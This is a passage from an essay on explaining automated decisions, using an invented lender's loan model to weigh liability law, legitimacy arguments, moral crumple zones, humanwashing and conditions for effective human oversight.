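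Cobbe, Lee and Singh extend the idea to the whole process in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021). They borrow from administrative law, in which courts review how an official reached a decision, and propose keeping records from the moment an organisation commissions a system until someone investigates its decisions. An explanation of the model's output would be one record among many. This seems right for the invented lender, where the most important fact about a bad month might be that a manager had cut the review time from five minutes to three, which a SHAP chart can't show. The obvious drawback is the volume of records, which could overwhelm a regulator.

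### What liability law adds

The EU's revised product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. If a defect causes certain kinds of harm, the manufacturer has to pay even if it was careful. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult with an opaque model. The directive therefore lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and to present it in an easily understandable form. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

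An injured person may win a claim without learning how the model reached its output, while the manufacturer may need a good explanation to defend itself. This gives some support to the view that explanations are dispensable, since injured people can be compensated without them.

But the directive would do little for the lender's applicants. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to some property and data. A patient hurt after software misread a scan might have a claim against the software's manufacturer, but someone wrongly refused a loan generally wouldn't, because neither financial loss nor discrimination counts on its own. A deployer also isn't normally liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the system. Claims against the lender would mostly rest on national negligence law, discrimination law and the GDPR's right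 to compensation for damage caused by a breach.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made negligence claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) reports that citizens' groups had already criticised the proposal for putting commercial secrets ahead of claimants' rights. The proposal also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which Wilson and colleagues see as an incentive to claim a "human in the loop" without being more specific. The withdrawal removed both that incentive and the help for claimants, so someone who sues a deployer for negligence must rely on national rules of evidence to find out what its reviewers saw and did.

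### Is a reliable system enough?

Buijsman replies to several philosophers who deny that a high-risk system has to be explainable. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), points out that medicine has often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that doctors explain their own decisions imperfectly. When nobody understands the underlying causes well, choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable can leave diseases undetected or put patients through unnecessary tests.

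Durán and Jongsma, in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), argue that people may trust a system's results if a reliable process produced them. Besides a good test score, they require that experts have reason to think the output is a sound basis for the decision. A program that rates criminality from photographs of faces would not qualify, however well it did in tests.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) disputes the supposed needs for explanation one at a time. It argues that a reliable process can justify a belief without an explanation, that developers can find discrimination in the distribution of outcomes and correct it without understanding the model, and that people can combine their own judgment with the system's if they know which features it considered. The argument about discrimination is strong, since a model can discriminate even when its SHAP chart shows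 nothing suspicious. The last argument is weak because, as Buijsman notes, experiments that showed people the important features have mostly found little or no improvement in their decisions.

Buijsman replies to his opponents using their own standard, outcomes, which also depend on the people who use the system. In one experiment he cites, people judged hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they mostly stuck to their own answers when the system disagreed.

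Buijsman also argues that accuracy at launch is little indication of how well an organisation will correct its mistakes. An applicant who suspects a wrong figure only needs to see the data, but one who accepts every figure and disputes the lender's conclusion needs to know its reasoning. Developers could also use explanations to correct mistakes, though he admits this may be partly wishful thinking. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, anyone could guess why. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose, and even after diagnosing one, developers have few ways to change a model's behaviour other than retraining it.

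The first argument could support taking people out of the process as well as giving them better explanations, since either might stop them from spoiling the output of an accurate system. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results despite these problems, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. He therefore adds arguments that don't depend on results. People have an interest in presenting their case, planning their lives around known rules and challenging mistakes themselves, even if someone else could have secured the same outcome for them.

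### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman's own proposal is that people should be able to explain the final decision, and that they can do so with an opaque system if its output is sufficiently separate from that decision. He gives three examples:

- A system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests. Clinicians make the diagnosis from test results that they understand.
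- In a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system examined the images independently. If either flagged a possible cancer, the patient went on to further tests.
- A health insurer's system automatically pays claims with high scores. An employee decides the rest without AI assistance, so a person can explain every rejection.

In each case the model still has an influence that nobody can fully explain. A woman flagged only by the AI may go through an anxious wait and a biopsy, and no radiologist can tell her what the system detected. If the sepsis system fails to suggest the right hypothesis, the clinician's account of her diagnosis will be accurate but won't mention the omission. Buijsman accepts that a false alarm in screening can be very harmful, but argues that the final diagnosis doesn't depend on the system.

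The insurer's design is the easiest for the invented lender to copy. In the week when the lender's model recommends 700 approvals and 300 refusals, the approvals include 70 future defaulters and the refusals include 80 good borrowers. The lender could approve the 700 automatically and have its reviewers decide the other 300 without seeing a score, with ten minutes for each file instead of three. If the reviewers were right about 75% of each kind of applicant, they would approve 60 of the 80 good borrowers and refuse 165 of the 220 who would default. Together with the 630 correct automatic approvals, that would make 855 right decisions, five more than by following the model.

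That gain is tiny, and it disappears if the reviewers are right less than about 73% of the time. With review, a person has considered every refusal and can give her own reasons for it, but 55 more loans go to people who can't repay them. A borrower who ends up in debt may well want to know why the lender approved her, whereas in insurance Buijsman can say that nobody needs to contest an approval.

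The reviewers would also soon realise that they only receive files the model scored badly, so hiding the score would not hide the model's recommendation. The insurer presents such cases as complicated and in need of human attention, and it pays a sizable share of them. But at the lender, nearly three in four of these applicants would default, so a reviewer could start refusing them by habit.

### The argument from legitimacy

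Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives a political reason for explanations. His argument has four main steps:

1. Organisations use computational systems to exercise power over people, and in particular to govern them.
2. Governing power has to serve good ends, but it must also follow proper procedures and be in the hands of those with a right to it.
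3. Power can meet those standards only if reasonably competent members of the community can find out whether it does.
4. They can find out only if the powerful can explain how they make decisions.

The first step clearly holds for a welfare agency, but less clearly for a lender. Lazar defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms by which an institution works. One small lender among fifty hardly does that for society, though a credit agency whose score most lenders follow might. Lazar accepts that his strict standards don't apply if a system isn't used to govern. There may still be other reasons to explain its decisions.

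Someone who cares only about results will reject the second step. Lazar answers that people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator, because liberty, equality between citizens and collective self-government all suffer when some people hold unchecked power, however well they use it. But he allows that a good enough end could override these objections, though something of moral value would still be lost. So the second step doesn't show that a hospital should give up a life-saving system because it is opaque.

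For the third step, Lazar imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables at random and in secret, with no record of the choice. A stranger who claims to be one of them and orders you to pick up some litter gives you no reason to obey, since you can't check the claim. The example makes a persuasive case that people need to be able to check who holds power. It doesn't show that every citizen must be able to inspect every system, and Lazar doesn't think they must. When secrecy is necessary, as in the military, elected representatives can receive the explanation on everyone's behalf. A bank could make a similar case for showing its fraud model to a regulator but not to its customers.

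The fourth step depends on a broad meaning of "explain". Lazar wants to know which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people contributed to the decision and with whose authority. He says technical explanations of how an opaque model works are not essential. His example of what such an inquiry can uncover is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged people's income over time and treated the average as what they had earned in each period. The government had no right to apply that rule. A feature attribution would have correctly identified income as the main factor, but this would not have raised concern.

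I think the argument therefore supports published rules and good records more strongly than it supports a chart on a reviewer's screen. It also gives Lazar a useful answer to London. People can accept an unexplained medical treatment because trials can verify that it works, they have reason to trust their doctor, and the doctor wants what they want. The invented lender, by contrast, can't verify its refusals, applicants have no particular reason to trust it, and it profits from avoiding some risks that they would like it to take.

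### Who gets the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated that it was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Early accounts concentrated on the operators' errors.

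An explanation can put a loan reviewer in the same position. "Missed payment: 0.275" accurately describes what went into the score, just as the light accurately indicated the signal, but it doesn't show whether the payment was really missed. An investigator who opens the file a year later, already knowing about the mix-up, will see the missed payment as a warning she ignored. If the two reviewers catch 40% of the model's 150 weekly errors, each lets through about 45 a week, or more than 2,000 a year, any of which could look careless in hindsight.

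In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policy documents and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, without evidence that they can. He warns that such policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result" (quoted in Wilson and colleagues). An agency can adopt a flawed system, cite the person checking it as a safeguard, and blame that person when the system fails. Green would require agencies to show that people can do the oversight before relying on it.

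Wilson and colleagues call the misleading use of such language "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They trace the "loop" to diagrams of remotely controlled machines, in which sensors send information to an operator, who sends instructions back. Most decision systems have no such return path. The lender's has none for refusals, because nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The paper doesn't measure how common humanwashing is, and I doubt that a better metaphor would change much by itself. Its practical advice is to ask, whenever a system is said to have a human in the loop, what effect that person has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

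### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to check whether an overseer has a real chance of preventing harm. She needs all four of the following:

| Condition | What it would mean for a loan reviewer | What the lender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Her override takes effect | Give her the authority, and don't let managers reverse overrides by default |
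| Epistemic access | She can tell when a recommendation is likely to be wrong | Provide documents, training, time and perhaps an explanation |
| Self-control | She can stay attentive and act on her own judgment | Keep shifts and workloads reasonable |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm to applicants | Avoid targets that reward speed alone |

The first three are also their conditions for moral responsibility. So if a reviewer couldn't have known that a recommendation was wrong, or couldn't have stopped it, her oversight was ineffective and she isn't to blame. A deployer can't consistently say that its reviewers lacked the means to catch an error and then discipline them for missing it.

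The definition would excuse a reviewer who had plenty of time but never opened the file, because she didn't know about the error, yet most people would blame her. It would be better to ask what she could reasonably have found out with the time and information she had, which depends as much on the lender as on her.

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that typically help or hinder oversight. Making the system more understandable, which includes explaining its output, contributes to only one of the four conditions, epistemic access, whereas training can contribute to all four. Time pressure harms epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power, because the overseer has no time to press an override button. Sterz and colleagues based the list on argument and earlier research, and say that parts of it still need testing.

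Requiring reviewers to account for their decisions may help or harm their judgment. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But if a reviewer has to give a written reason only when she overrides the system, she may confirm a recommendation that she doubts. Suppose she has three minutes per case and a written reason takes one minute. Each override then uses a third of her time on the case for writing that she could avoid by confirming. The lender could reduce this bias by picking some cases at random before the reviewer decides and requiring a reason even if she confirms the recommendation. With 100 overrides and 100 such confirmations a week, writing the reasons would take 200 of the reviewers' 3,000 minutes.

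### From single cases to patterns

Even a reviewer who meets all four conditions sees one file at a time. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into layers. Real-time overseers deal with individual outputs. Systemic overseers look at many cases together and can retrain the model or redesign the work. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects a wrong report, a safety officer looks for trends in those corrections, and a governance committee can restrict the system to certain groups of patients.

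The layers only work if information moves between them. A reviewer who suspects that the model misjudges freelancers needs a named person to tell, and that person needs the authority to act on it. Gaube and colleagues found a weakness of this kind when they tried out their documentation template on a hiring process with two official overseers. Writing down the overseers' roles revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. The lender also has two reviewers, each of whom could assume that the other had reported the problem.

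Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. For example, a lender can give reviewers the formal right to override decisions while their colleagues tease them for being slow. Herrmann also describes a choice management makes before review begins, between using only systems that have proved highly reliable and accepting less reliable ones under strict oversight. A lender that buys a cheaper, weaker model and then spends little on review has done neither, and should have to account for that.

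To show later what happened in a case, the lender would need to keep at least:

- the data the model used, where they came from and which version of the model was running
- the recommendation and the explanation exactly as the reviewer saw them
- which other documents she could open, and how long she had
- her decision and any reasons she gave
- who approved the model, the review time and any later changes to them

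The lender should store the original explanation because a method such as SHAP may give different top reasons when it is rerun. The last item is part of what Lazar calls an audit trail, which leads from a decision back to the people who authorised it. These records can protect a reviewer by proving that she never had the document that mattered. They can also be used to monitor how fast she clicks, so the lender should decide in advance who may see them and for what purpose.

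Records also make it possible to find patterns in errors that look like isolated cases. Over 13 weeks, the lender's model would recommend 3,900 refusals. Suppose 780 of them concern self-employed people, and reviewers override 156 of those and 156 of the other 3,120. A manager who compared only the counts would miss that reviewers override refusals of self-employed people at four times the rate of the others (20% versus 5%). Each reviewer would have made only about six such overrides a week and might never have noticed the pattern.

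The difference doesn't prove that the model is wrong, because the reviewers may be more lenient towards self-employed people. To find out, the lender would have to check whether the loans the reviewers approved are repaid. If most are, some of the 624 self-employed applicants whose refusals the reviewers confirmed were probably good risks too. The lender could then reopen those files and give every new case of that kind a longer review until the provider corrects the model. Responsibility for these steps lies with the people who can order them, which the reviewers can't.
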